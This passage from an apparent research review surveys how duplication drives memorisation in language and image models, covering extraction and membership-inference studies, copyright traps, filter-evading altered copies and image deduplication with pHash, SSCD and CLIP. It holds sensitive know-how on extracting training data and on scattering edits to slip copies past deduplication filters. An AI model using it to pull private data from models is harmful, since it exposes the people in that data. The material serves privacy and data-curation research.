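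Memorisation rises with duplication along a different curve when a model is prompted with the start of a passage. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. They took passages of 50 to 500 tokens that occurred between 2 and 900 times, gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens, and checked whether it completed the passage exactly. The success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500.

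Copying rises faster than the number of copies in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment and more slowly in Carlini and colleagues', but the results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often the model produced a passage without a prompt, which required it to generate the opening itself. Carlini and colleagues supplied the opening and tested only whether the model could finish the passage. Once it can, further copies in the training data cannot improve that result, though they may still make the passage appear more often in unprompted text.

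Extraction also succeeds more often with larger models and longer prompts. In the GPT-Neo tests, a tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages when the prompt had 50 tokens and 65% when it had 450. These percentages come from a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages. From a random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of The Pile was extractable from this model.

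The training format also affects how memorisation changes with repetition. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two models with 3 billion parameters on web text and book excerpts, which they repeated between 1 and 128 times. One model learned to predict text from left to right. The other trained largely on documents rearranged so that it predicted the middle of a passage from its beginning and end. Developers of coding models often use this format because programmers want suggestions in the middle of a file.

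In the left-to-right model, extraction again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions. In the fill-in-the-middle model, it rose roughly linearly, so it was lower at first but higher for 32-token passages after 128 repetitions. This is likely because each repetition split the excerpt at different points, so the model never trained on the same task twice. A number of copies that is fairly safe in one model may therefore not be safe in another.

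Personal data is also easier to extract when it is repeated. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports attempts to recover email addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence included in The Pile. Over 63 runs, the attacks recovered 0.17% of addresses that occurred once (3 of 1,806) and 27% of those that occurred at least 50 times (1,191 of 4,422). The rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. Many of the repeated addresses came from signatures, which senders' software copies into every message and quoted reply. A filter that compares whole documents would leave many of these copies in place.

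### Detecting text that occurs once

Kandpal and colleagues also tested membership inference on sequences that a 345-million-parameter model had generated, some copied from its training data and others new. Each test compared the model's perplexity on a sequence with an estimate of how predictable the sequence was in general. The best test took this estimate from a second language model.

The ROC AUC reached 0.90 for sequences that occurred many times in the training data. For those that occurred once, all the tests scored close to 0.5, or chance, but the best test could still recognise a small group of them quite well. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 10% of the sequences that occurred once, compared with 60% of those that occurred many times.

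In practice, this test would still produce many false alarms. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 1,000 of the 100-character spans the model generated was copied from the training data, so a million spans would include about 1,000 copies. If all of those copies came from text that occurred once in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 100 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other spans.

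Deduplication made copying much rarer in the C4 models, but an attacker with a suitable second model could recognise the remaining copies about as well as before. The AUCs of two tests for recognising copies fell from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68, but the AUC of a third test, which used a second model, fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the few training sequences a deduplicated model still reproduces may be unusual ones, which are easier to recognise.

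Removing duplicates also matters for differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the model. If the same document occurs 100 times, the method limits the effect of each copy, but the effects can add up. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that developers who use differential privacy still need to deduplicate.

### Passages that were very common before filtering

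Carlini and colleagues used the C4 models to test whether deduplication had worked equally well for rare and common passages, grouping passages by how often they occurred in the original C4. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained on the original data completed 3.6%, and the model trained without repeated strings completed 1.2%. This threefold reduction is smaller than the tenfold reduction in unprompted copying, which suggests that deduplication does less to stop someone who already has the start of a passage from recovering the rest.

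Deduplication reduced memorisation of passages with up to about 100 copies in the original data, but not of passages with more. In the models trained on deduplicated data, passages that originally had at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those with fewer.

Carlini and colleagues think the filters missed some copies. A filter with a low error rate can still leave many copies of a very common passage. If it removed 99.9% of the copies of the wedding sentence, about 61 would remain, which is more than most passages had before filtering. Some of the remaining copies are fuzzy duplicates, which a filter can miss because a few words differ.

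Predictability may also explain part of the result. Carlini and colleagues tested T5, another family of models trained on C4, and found that passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to complete than passages with 159 to 196. Many passages in the group with fewer copies were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. The most common passages in C4 may likewise include many that a model could guess from similar text, even if the filter had removed every copy.

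Deduplication looks much better in results from OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with The Pile. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller share of The Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. But OPT's developers had also removed parts of The Pile and added other sources, so Carlini and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from deduplication.

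### Counterfactual memorisation

Tests based on copying mostly find common text, such as licences and templates. To find rare information that a model learned from one document, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compared models that had trained on the document with models that had not. The counterfactual memorisation of a document x is

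mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x.

Accuracy here is the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the real text before each one. If models trained with the document predict 70% of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 30%, the score is the difference, 0.4. A document that both groups predict well scores close to 0, even if they often reproduce it.

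Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document. Training a new set of models for each document would have taken far too much computation.

Documents with many near-duplicates tend to have low scores on this measure. Suppose a document has 10 near-duplicates and a model is trained on a random quarter of the data. The training set has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of including at least one of the near-duplicates, so leaving out the document itself makes little difference. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. Unusual text, such as articles in capital letters, tables, and pages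 in several languages, had the highest scores.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the original C4 with the version from which Lee and colleagues had removed near-duplicates, and found no significant difference in the distribution of scores. The filter had removed only about 3% of the documents, and many near-duplicates remained. Some were placeholder pages for former pupils of American schools, identical except for the names of the person and the school.

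This result is consistent with the large fall in copying, because removing a few very common texts can greatly reduce how much a model copies while leaving most documents untouched. Deduplication could even raise the score of a document that the filter keeps, because models trained without that document would no longer see a near-duplicate of it. Counterfactual memorisation therefore shows that a model may learn private details from a document that occurs only once, a risk that deduplication cannot remove. The experiment probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary training, since each model trained for 60 epochs and memorisation grew with every epoch.

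### Number of copies, size of dataset and timing

In ordinary web data, common passages are often more formulaic than rare ones and differ in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much of their memorisation comes from repetition. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by inserting book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into the training data. They assigned each text at random to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first deleted documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

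Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same texts inserted the same number of times in both datasets. In nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when it trained on the larger dataset. They conclude that the risk of memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the dataset, and they recommend diluting sensitive data with more text.

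Memorisation also depends on when the copies appear in training, as well as on their share of the dataset. In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted the texts only during certain parts of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread throughout. These models saw the same number of copies in datasets of the same size, so the timing must have made the difference. Forgetting may also explain part of the dilution effect, because copies in a larger dataset are further apart.

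Deduplication may make a model memorise documents that were always unique slightly better, because less other text dilutes them, unless the developer replaces what the filter removed with other text. If a filter removes half of a dataset, as Beam's near-duplicate filter did, each document that had no duplicates makes up twice as large a share of what remains. Deduplication still helps greatly with a text that goes from 100 copies to one, since its share falls fiftyfold.

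The Hubble models also provide a cleaner test of membership inference, because texts were included in the training data or left out at random. The table gives the highest AUC among four attacks on the model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens.

| Copies in training data | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
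| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kandpal and colleagues' finding about text that occurs once therefore still held, at least on average, in a larger and more recent model. Once texts had been inserted 64 times, the attacks could distinguish them from unseen texts almost perfectly. The 8-billion-parameter model also memorised texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model, so a filter that leaves a few copies may be adequate for a small model but not for a large one.

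The number of copies needed to detect memorisation also depends on the test. When Wikipedia passages occurred four times, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted them measurably better than unseen passages, but it did not reproduce more of them word for word until they occurred 16 times.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the same biographies instead of identical copies, and the models could still supply personal details about the people described. When the prompt gave only a person's name and the biography had occurred many times, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after training on paraphrases than on identical copies. Removing copies with the same wording would therefore not stop a model from learning a private fact that many pages express in different ways.

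### Extraction from more recent models

Recent models still reproduce some of their training data. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model completed 0.74% of them with the exact next 50 tokens, and guessing explains almost none of these matches.

Models memorise some books much more than others. Cooper and colleagues compared several books in the training data of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 with later books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorised if the 70-billion-parameter version of the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in the later book. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

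Most of these passages would be very hard to extract, and the model gave some of them probabilities too low for anyone to expect to obtain them by sampling. Passages with at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long, nearly word-for-word passages of some books from commercial models available in 2025, but most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

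These results show that memorisation persists, but not how much of it comes from duplicates. A popular book may occur in a dataset as several full copies and as thousands of quotations on other pages, and a whole-document filter would leave the quotations in place.

The tenfold reduction that Lee and colleagues found is also a poor guide to what another filter would achieve today. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that the creators of widely used datasets, including FineWeb-Edu and Dolma, already deduplicate aggressively, though near-duplicate documents and paraphrased templates remain. A similar filter would probably remove far fewer copies from these datasets than Lee and colleagues found in C4.

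The same paper describes a shortage of high-quality public text, which has led developers to train on the same data for several epochs. Over four epochs, a model trains four times on a document that occurs only once in the dataset. Deduplication limits how often a text occurs in the dataset, but developers who want to limit memorisation also have to consider the number of epochs.

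## Altered copies that text filters leave in place

Near-duplicate filters catch many altered copies, but how many they miss depends on the number and position of the changes.

### How scattered edits lower similarity

Suppose someone changes 30 words in a 1,000-word document, and no two changes are close together. The original has 996 five-word shingles. Each changed word alters the five shingles that contain it, so the copy loses 150 of the original's shingles and gains 150 new ones. The two versions share 846 shingles and contain 1,146 distinct shingles in total, so their Jaccard similarity is about 0.74, even though 97% of the words are the same.

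The table shows the chance that FineWeb's setting of 14 bands of 8 hashes would match the copy to the original.

| Separated word changes | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 99.98% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 96% |
| 30 | 0.74 | 73% |
| 60 | 0.54 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

If the 30 changed words were adjacent, they would alter only 34 shingles. The similarity would be 0.93, and the filter would almost certainly find the copy. Scattered changes lower the similarity more when the shingles are longer. With 13-word shingles and a threshold of 0.8, the setting used for the training set SlimPajama, nine separated changes to a 1,000-word document are enough to bring the similarity below the threshold.

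Two altered copies can also differ more from each other than from the original. If each has 30 changes, all in different places, they differ from each other in 60 places and have a similarity of 0.54. When the original is missing from the dataset, the filter has only a 9% chance of matching the two copies directly.

Counting edits would identify every copy in the table, because even 100 changes leave an edit similarity of 0.9. But pipelines that count edits, such as the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, do so only for pairs that MinHash has flagged, so they never check the copies MinHash misses.

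A rule that deletes exact repeats of 50 or more tokens is even easier to evade. Changing one token in every 50 leaves no run long enough to match, so 20 well-placed changes can hide a 1,000-token document. MinHash would probably still catch a whole document with so few changes, but not a short passage copied into documents that otherwise have nothing in common. If such a passage is 100 tokens long, two changes can hide it from both filters by splitting it into runs of 33 tokens or fewer.

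### Copyright traps

These missed copies matter for memorisation only if the model learns from them much as it learns from exact repeats. Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on copyright traps, which are made-up passages that an author hides in a work to test later whether a model was trained on it. Because the passage occurs nowhere else, detecting it with a membership inference test is evidence that the work was in the training data.

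Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested the idea in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) on CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. They inserted traps of 25, 50 or 100 tokens into public-domain books, up to 1,000 times per book. Detection reached an AUC of 0.75 for 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, but the tests could not detect traps repeated 100 times. In the Hubble experiments, 64 copies were enough for almost perfect detection. The Hubble model was about six times larger and its dataset was a sixth of the size, which probably explains much of the difference.

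A string filter removes a passage that appears in 1,000 identical copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) therefore tested traps whose wording varied from copy to copy. They wrote 100 reference passages of 100 tokens and inserted each into its own book ten times, once unchanged and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then trained the finished CroissantLLM further on the 100 books and tested whether they could use the model to tell the reference passages from 100 similar ones it had not seen.

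The AUC was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59 with a single copy. The table gives the results for altered copies, along with the average length of the longest run of tokens that any two copies of a passage shared.

| Tokens replaced in each altered copy | AUC, random positions | Longest shared run | AUC, evenly spread positions | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 91 | 0.90 | 91 |
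| 4 | 0.87 | 61 | 0.86 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 | 0.83 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 26 | 0.75 | 11 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 | 0.65 | 6 |

Replacing four tokens at random preserved about nine-tenths of the gain from repetition. Spacing the four changes evenly gave almost the same AUC, but usually left no shared run long enough for a 50-token filter to find. Even with about a third of the tokens replaced, the altered copies made the reference passage easier to detect than a single copy did.

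The absolute scores are a poor guide to ordinary training, because the traps made up about 1% of a very small dataset of 8.7 million tokens. The comparison between altered and exact copies is more informative. Shilov and colleagues repeated it with different learning rates, which changed how much the model memorised overall, and altered copies always led to almost as much memorisation as exact ones.

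### How much an altered copy counts

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, define the exact duplicate equivalent, or ρ, to measure how much an altered copy adds to memorisation. A copy with a ρ of 1 adds as much as an exact copy, and one with a ρ of 0 adds nothing.

To calculate ρ, they first trained models on different numbers of exact copies and recorded the AUC for each number. They then trained a model on one exact copy and nine altered ones, and looked up how many exact copies would have given the same AUC. In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, the result was 6.36 exact copies. Subtracting the one exact copy leaves 5.36 for the nine altered copies, so each had a ρ of 5.36/9, or about 0.60.

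For GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, ρ averaged about 0.8 with 5 tokens replaced, 0.65 with 10, 0.45 with 20 and 0.19 with 50. Results were similar for three models from Google, Microsoft and Meta with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore add more to memorisation than one exact copy.

When Shilov and colleagues cut a passage into 20-token pieces and put one random token between consecutive pieces, ρ was 0.83. With ten random tokens in each gap, it was still 0.70. When the same pieces were scattered separately through the training data, ρ was only 0.48, so in the first two cases the model must also have learned how the pieces fit together. A filter that looks for 50-token matches would find none of these copies, since no matching run is longer than 20 tokens.

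Changing the order of the text lowered ρ more. It fell to about 0.53 when a tenth of all token pairs were in the wrong order. A copy with long blocks shuffled may still score as almost identical to the original under a MinHash filter, yet add much less to memorisation than a copy with a few scattered changes, which the filter is more likely to miss.

Shilov and colleagues compared several measures of similarity with ρ. The number of token edits tracked ρ well across replacements, insertions and shuffling. Jaccard similarity with 13-token shingles did not, because it was close to zero for most of the altered passages, however much they added to memorisation.

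Altered copies also made passages easier to extract. A larger, 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and generated the rest. The average edit-based similarity between its continuation and the real one was 0.11 after training on one exact copy, 0.20 after one exact copy and nine with 10 tokens replaced, and 0.34 after ten exact copies. Even after ten exact copies, the model continued only 5 of 100 passages word for word.

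### Wording and meaning

An altered copy usually keeps much of the original's meaning as well as its wording, so either could explain these results. To separate the two, Shilov and colleagues replaced the same number of tokens with either plausible alternatives or random ones. With 10 replacements, ρ was 0.65 for plausible tokens and 0.54 for random ones. With 15 plausible replacements, ρ was 0.52, so replacing five more tokens reduced memorisation slightly more than making the original 10 replacements random.

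Shilov and colleagues also had three language models paraphrase the passages. The paraphrases had a ρ of only 0.13 to 0.34, with the highest values for those that shared the most four-token runs with the original. The researchers conclude that memorisation is mainly syntactic, in that it depends more on particular tokens than on what the text means.

Meaning may still have a small effect. Paraphrases by GPT-4o shared about 29 four-token runs with the original and had a ρ of 0.34. Copies with 25 random replacements shared more runs, about 33, but had a lower ρ of 0.29. If only shared wording mattered, the copies with random replacements would have the higher ρ. Either the meaning of the paraphrases or their fluent phrasing could explain the difference.

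The balance may also change as models improve. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered each of 1,000 web texts in several ways, such as dropping words, changing capitalisation or translating it into Chinese, French or German. They then compared gradients, the adjustments to a model's parameters that training on a text would produce. The gradients for a text and its translation were consistently more alike than those for two unrelated English texts in more capable models, but often no more alike in weaker ones.

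Translations and paraphrases may therefore act more like repeats as models get larger. But Kazdan and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on a French translation could reproduce the English original word for word, and similar gradients do not show that it could. Wei and colleagues found that models learn personal details from paraphrased biographies, which fits both results because a model can learn a fact without memorising any one version of it.

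*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), an Imperial College London news report on the research, describes colleagues who ask a chatbot to improve an email summary, rewrite slides and draft talking points for the same confidential project. If the developer trained on those chats, each one could pass a text filter. The experiments suggest that the risk of word-for-word memorisation would be greatest if the colleagues pasted in the same sentences with small changes, and much lower if they described the project in their own words.

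### Fuzzy duplicates in existing datasets

Fuzzy duplicates are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues (2024) took 2,000 passages that occurred between 32 and 1,024 times in The Pile and looked for versions with up to four of 100 tokens replaced. Almost 30% of the passages had at least one such version, and 10% had at least as many fuzzy duplicates as exact ones. These figures are minimums because the search covered only text that itself occurred more than once.

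Altered copies complicate experiments that relate memorisation to the number of copies. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, counted exact copies in The Pile. If a passage with 100 exact copies also had 100 slightly altered ones, the count would understate how much the model trained on it. Studies that insert new texts a known number of times, as Wei and colleagues did, largely avoid this problem.

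For the 2026 paper, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which made up almost half of the original data, but more than 700,000 different 100-token sequences still occurred at least 1,000 times each.

Shilov and colleagues sampled 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched for altered versions. The average sequence had about 3,000 altered copies within 10 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. These included software licences with small formatting differences, near-identical book excerpts, and Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow the same template. The team estimated these counts from a scan of 5% of the dataset. They chose very common sequences and did not expect a random passage to have nearly as many altered copies.

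Shilov and colleagues then estimated that a 50-token string filter would remove most of the closest copies, but would still leave each sequence with about 2,500 copies within 20 edits and 6,000 within 30. If each of the 2,500 copies counted for at least 0.3 of an exact copy, together they would have the effect of at least 750 exact copies. That figure is uncertain, because they measured this fraction (ρ) with only nine altered copies, and the effect of each copy may differ when there are thousands.

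The altered copies that text filters leave in place support Carlini and colleagues' view that the most common passages in C4 remained easier to extract after deduplication because the filter had missed some copies.

The problem may grow with the size of the dataset. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and measured each document's distance to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Larger samples naturally contain closer neighbours, but in samples of more than about 10 million documents the distances shrank faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. In a dataset of text written by language models, this faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that sample size.

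### Completing passages after every exact copy is gone

Deleting every copy of a passage is a stronger test than leaving one. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these 50-token passages.

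Liu and colleagues then deleted every exact occurrence of the passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

Many of the surviving completions came from templates. Genealogy sites published the same paragraph for different surnames, and a study-guide site published the same citation for different books. Liu and colleagues searched for altered versions of a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one. By Cooper and colleagues' definition, these passages were therefore still in the training set.

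Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with filters that deleted any 50-token stretch of text sharing a short run of tokens (an n-gram) with a memorised passage. When a match of five tokens was enough for deletion, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. Most of the passages it completed were patterns that a model can continue without memorising them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

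Some of the 40% is probably guessing as well, since 25 tokens of a standard template can be easy to predict. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar deletion experiment with an OLMo 2 model and also found that many memorised passages were licences and other boilerplate. The paper used the same 25-token test, which is less demanding than the 50-token continuations that Cooper and colleagues used to rule out most guessing.

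A further experiment by Liu and colleagues removes much of this doubt, because it used recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen. They trained existing models further on many deliberately altered versions of a text. None of these versions shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original, so a check for shared n-grams would have found no copy of it in the training data. After this training, several models could reproduce the original almost exactly, and larger models generally did better.

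### The cost of stricter filters

Counting less similar texts as duplicates would catch more altered copies, but it soon deletes text that developers want to keep. When Liu and colleagues tested n-gram filters, deleting exact matches removed 0.05% of the training tokens. Requiring a shared run of only 20 tokens removed 0.6%, requiring 10 removed 1.6%, and requiring five removed 31%.

The passages targeted for removal contained only about 7.6 million tokens, but the five-token filter deleted more than 10 billion. Five-token runs include everyday phrases that unrelated writers use. A general filter would delete even more at this setting, because it would remove repeats of every passage in the dataset, not just those the model had memorised.

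Lowering the threshold of a MinHash filter to catch altered copies can also make it delete original text. Finding a 1,000-word copy with 60 separated changes requires a threshold of about 0.54. If two newspapers print the same 700-word agency report and each adds 300 words of its own, the articles share 696 of their 1,296 distinct shingles, so their similarity is also about 0.54. Deleting one version loses 60 changed words in the first case and 300 words of original reporting in the second.

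Edit similarity can distinguish these cases. The copy with 60 changes scores 0.94, and the two news articles score about 0.7. A developer could use a looser MinHash setting to find candidate pairs, then delete a copy only if the pair's edit similarity is also high. Rearranging FineWeb's 112 hashes into 28 bands of 4 would raise the chance of finding a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.54 from 9% to 91%.

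The looser setting also selects many more pairs for checking that are not copies. It would select about 20% of pairs with a similarity of 0.3, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 under the original setting, and the pipeline would have to check each one. Counting the edits between individual passages takes even more computation. Shilov and colleagues needed 96 hours on 80 processors to search 5% of SlimPajama for altered versions of 300 sequences, even though they skipped the edit count wherever two passages had few tokens in common.

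Comparing embeddings would catch more paraphrases, but Liu (2025), in a talk on the n-gram experiments titled *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, says it takes too much computation for trillions of tokens. If memorisation depends mainly on wording, much of that computation would go to texts that add little to it. Shilov and colleagues suggest that stricter filtering by wording might improve training efficiency more than semantic deduplication, but they have not tested this.

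Shortening the string filter's minimum match from 50 tokens to 20 would catch more altered passages, but Shilov and colleagues estimate that it would still leave thousands of copies of each common sequence, each copy with 20 to 50 edits. The shorter match would also remove more quotations and standard phrases from documents.

The value of an altered copy depends on what was changed, so even a perfect measure of the amount of editing could not show which copies to keep. Two articles about French communes may differ only in a name, a location and a population figure, but deleting one to reduce repetition of the template would also remove the only description of a place. Correcting typos can involve just as many edits and add no information.

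Developers could lose less data by applying strict rules only where copying would do the most harm, such as to medical records, private messages or licensed books. Liu and colleagues' filters were selective in this way, so matching runs of 10 tokens removed only 1.6% of the data. But a selective filter needs a list of passages to protect. Liu and colleagues made theirs by training a model and checking what it had memorised, so a developer using the same method would have to train the model twice.

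## Duplicate images and copying by image generators

Image datasets contain altered copies too. When a website shrinks a photograph or saves it again at lower quality, almost every byte of the file changes, but the picture looks the same. Developers find such copies with several kinds of detector, which differ mainly in how much a picture can change before they stop matching it to the original.

### File hashes and perceptual hashes

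The strictest way to detect duplicate images is to compare hashes of the files' bytes, such as MD5 hashes. This method has no threshold, because two hashes either match or they don't. It almost never matches two different pictures by accident, but it finds only exact copies, because re-encoding, cropping or recolouring an image changes its hash.

A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe using one called pHash to build an open dataset of 103.8 million captioned images. pHash converts each picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the picture as a sum of light and dark patterns, from broad to fine. It keeps the strengths of the 64 broadest patterns and records a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for the rest.

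The Hamming distance between two pictures is the number of these 64 bits that differ, and the developer chooses the largest distance that counts as a duplicate. Aubin and colleagues found that copies at a distance of 2 looked identical and differed only in compression or a few pixels, while copies at a distance of 4 differed slightly in resolution or colouring. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 bits by chance.

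Because pHash ignores fine detail, it tolerates mild recompression, resizing and small overlays. It works poorly on crops, mirror images and stronger colour changes, which alter the broad patterns. Mirroring a picture, for example, reverses the sign of half of the 64 strengths, which can change about 32 bits. A threshold loose enough to catch mirrored copies would therefore also match many unrelated pictures.

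Even a strict threshold produces some false matches. At a distance of only 1, Aubin and colleagues found groups of unrelated pictures that shared a simple layout, such as a shoe, a memory card and a drawing of a pill, each centred on a white background.

### CLIP and SSCD embeddings

More tolerant detectors compare embeddings, usually by cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

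Many developers use embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) grouped pictures with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 and found that pictures in the same group could differ in zoom, colour or pattern. But captions mostly describe a picture's subject, so CLIP may also give high scores to two different photographs of the same thing.

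SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) is a network trained specifically to recognise copied images. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues developed it at Meta for content moderation, where users sometimes edit banned pictures to get them past a filter, and described it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). Under their definition, two pictures are copies only if both come from the same original image, so two separate photographs of one building are not.

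To train SSCD, Pizzi and colleagues made two altered versions of each picture and taught the network to give them similar embeddings, and to give other pictures different ones. The alterations included cropping, mirroring, recolouring, blurring, rotation, JPEG compression, and adding text and emoji. They sometimes pasted part of one picture into another. They also trained the network to push each embedding away from its nearest neighbour among the other pictures. This spreads the embeddings more evenly, so that a single threshold works about equally well for different kinds of picture.

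| Change to the copy | File hash | pHash | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild recompression or resizing | Misses it | Usually finds it | Usually finds it |
| Small overlay | Misses it | Usually finds it | Usually finds it |
| Large crop or mirror image | Misses it | Often misses it | Usually finds it |
| Strong colour change | Misses it | Often misses it | Usually finds it |

Aubin and colleagues set their SSCD threshold at 0.75. On a public benchmark, about 90% of the pairs that SSCD matches at this threshold are real copies. In their own data, the pairs they inspected above 0.75 were consistently crops, mirror images, recoloured versions or watermarked copies, while those below it were related but different pictures, such as separate shots from one series. They used SSCD to remove 5.22 million near-duplicates from about 117 million images that had already passed through pHash.

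SSCD largely ignores the wording of text in images. Two bar charts made from one template had a similarity of 0.92, although their titles and data were completely different. The filter would delete one of them, even though a model could learn to draw text from both. pHash did better on this pair, giving a distance of 20.

### The duplicates in LAION-2B

LAION-2B is a public list of about two billion images with English captions. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, took their training data from it. In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023), Webster, Rabin and colleagues searched the whole list for duplicates. The creators of LAION had already computed a CLIP embedding for every image, so the team could search these without processing the images.

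The size of the embeddings was still a problem, since the larger ones contain 1,024 numbers each, or about 8 terabytes for two billion images at four bytes per number. Webster and colleagues therefore trained a small network to compress each embedding to 128 numbers while keeping every image close to its caption and to its nearest neighbour in a batch of 10 million images.

They then compressed the result further. Their program sorted the images into 65,536 groups and recorded how each embedding differed from the centre of its group. It split this difference into 4 or 16 pieces, depending on the version, and replaced each piece with the most similar of 256 standard pieces. One byte can identify a standard piece, so the smallest version needed 4 bytes per image, plus an identifier. The program looked up an image by searching only the nearest groups. The whole job took several days on a machine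 with 32 gigabytes of memory.

Heavy compression distorts distances, so even an image and its own compressed entry are some distance apart, and a fixed cut-off worked poorly. But identical images have the same compressed entry, so an image should be as far from its copy's entry as from its own. Webster and colleagues counted two images as duplicates if these distances differed by less than 1%. If an image is 0.500 from its own entry, a neighbour whose entry is 0.503 away counts as a duplicate, and one whose entry is 0.510 away does not.

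Three versions of the search found 625 million, 640 million and 682 million duplicates, the last being about a third of the dataset. In each version, 91% or 92% of the matches were also duplicates according to the uncompressed CLIP embeddings. That figure accounts for errors added by compression, but not for cases where CLIP itself confuses different pictures. The team tried to limit those cases by choosing a conservative threshold for the uncompressed embeddings after looking at examples.

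Webster (2023) later reported in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* that around 500 million of the duplicates were identical files, so an ordinary file hash would have found most of the duplicates. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) explain in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that creators of image datasets commonly removed only entries with the same web address and caption. This method misses any copy of a file posted on another website.

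### Recovering training images

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, its developers added random noise to pictures, and the model learned to predict the noise using each picture's caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. Different starting noise normally produces a different picture.

Nasr and colleagues used this variation to detect copying. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, or 175 million in total. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the result as a probable copy and compared it with the training image. Many different pictures were wrongly measured as similar because they shared a grey background, so the team divided each picture into 16 tiles and judged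 similarity by the tile that differed most.

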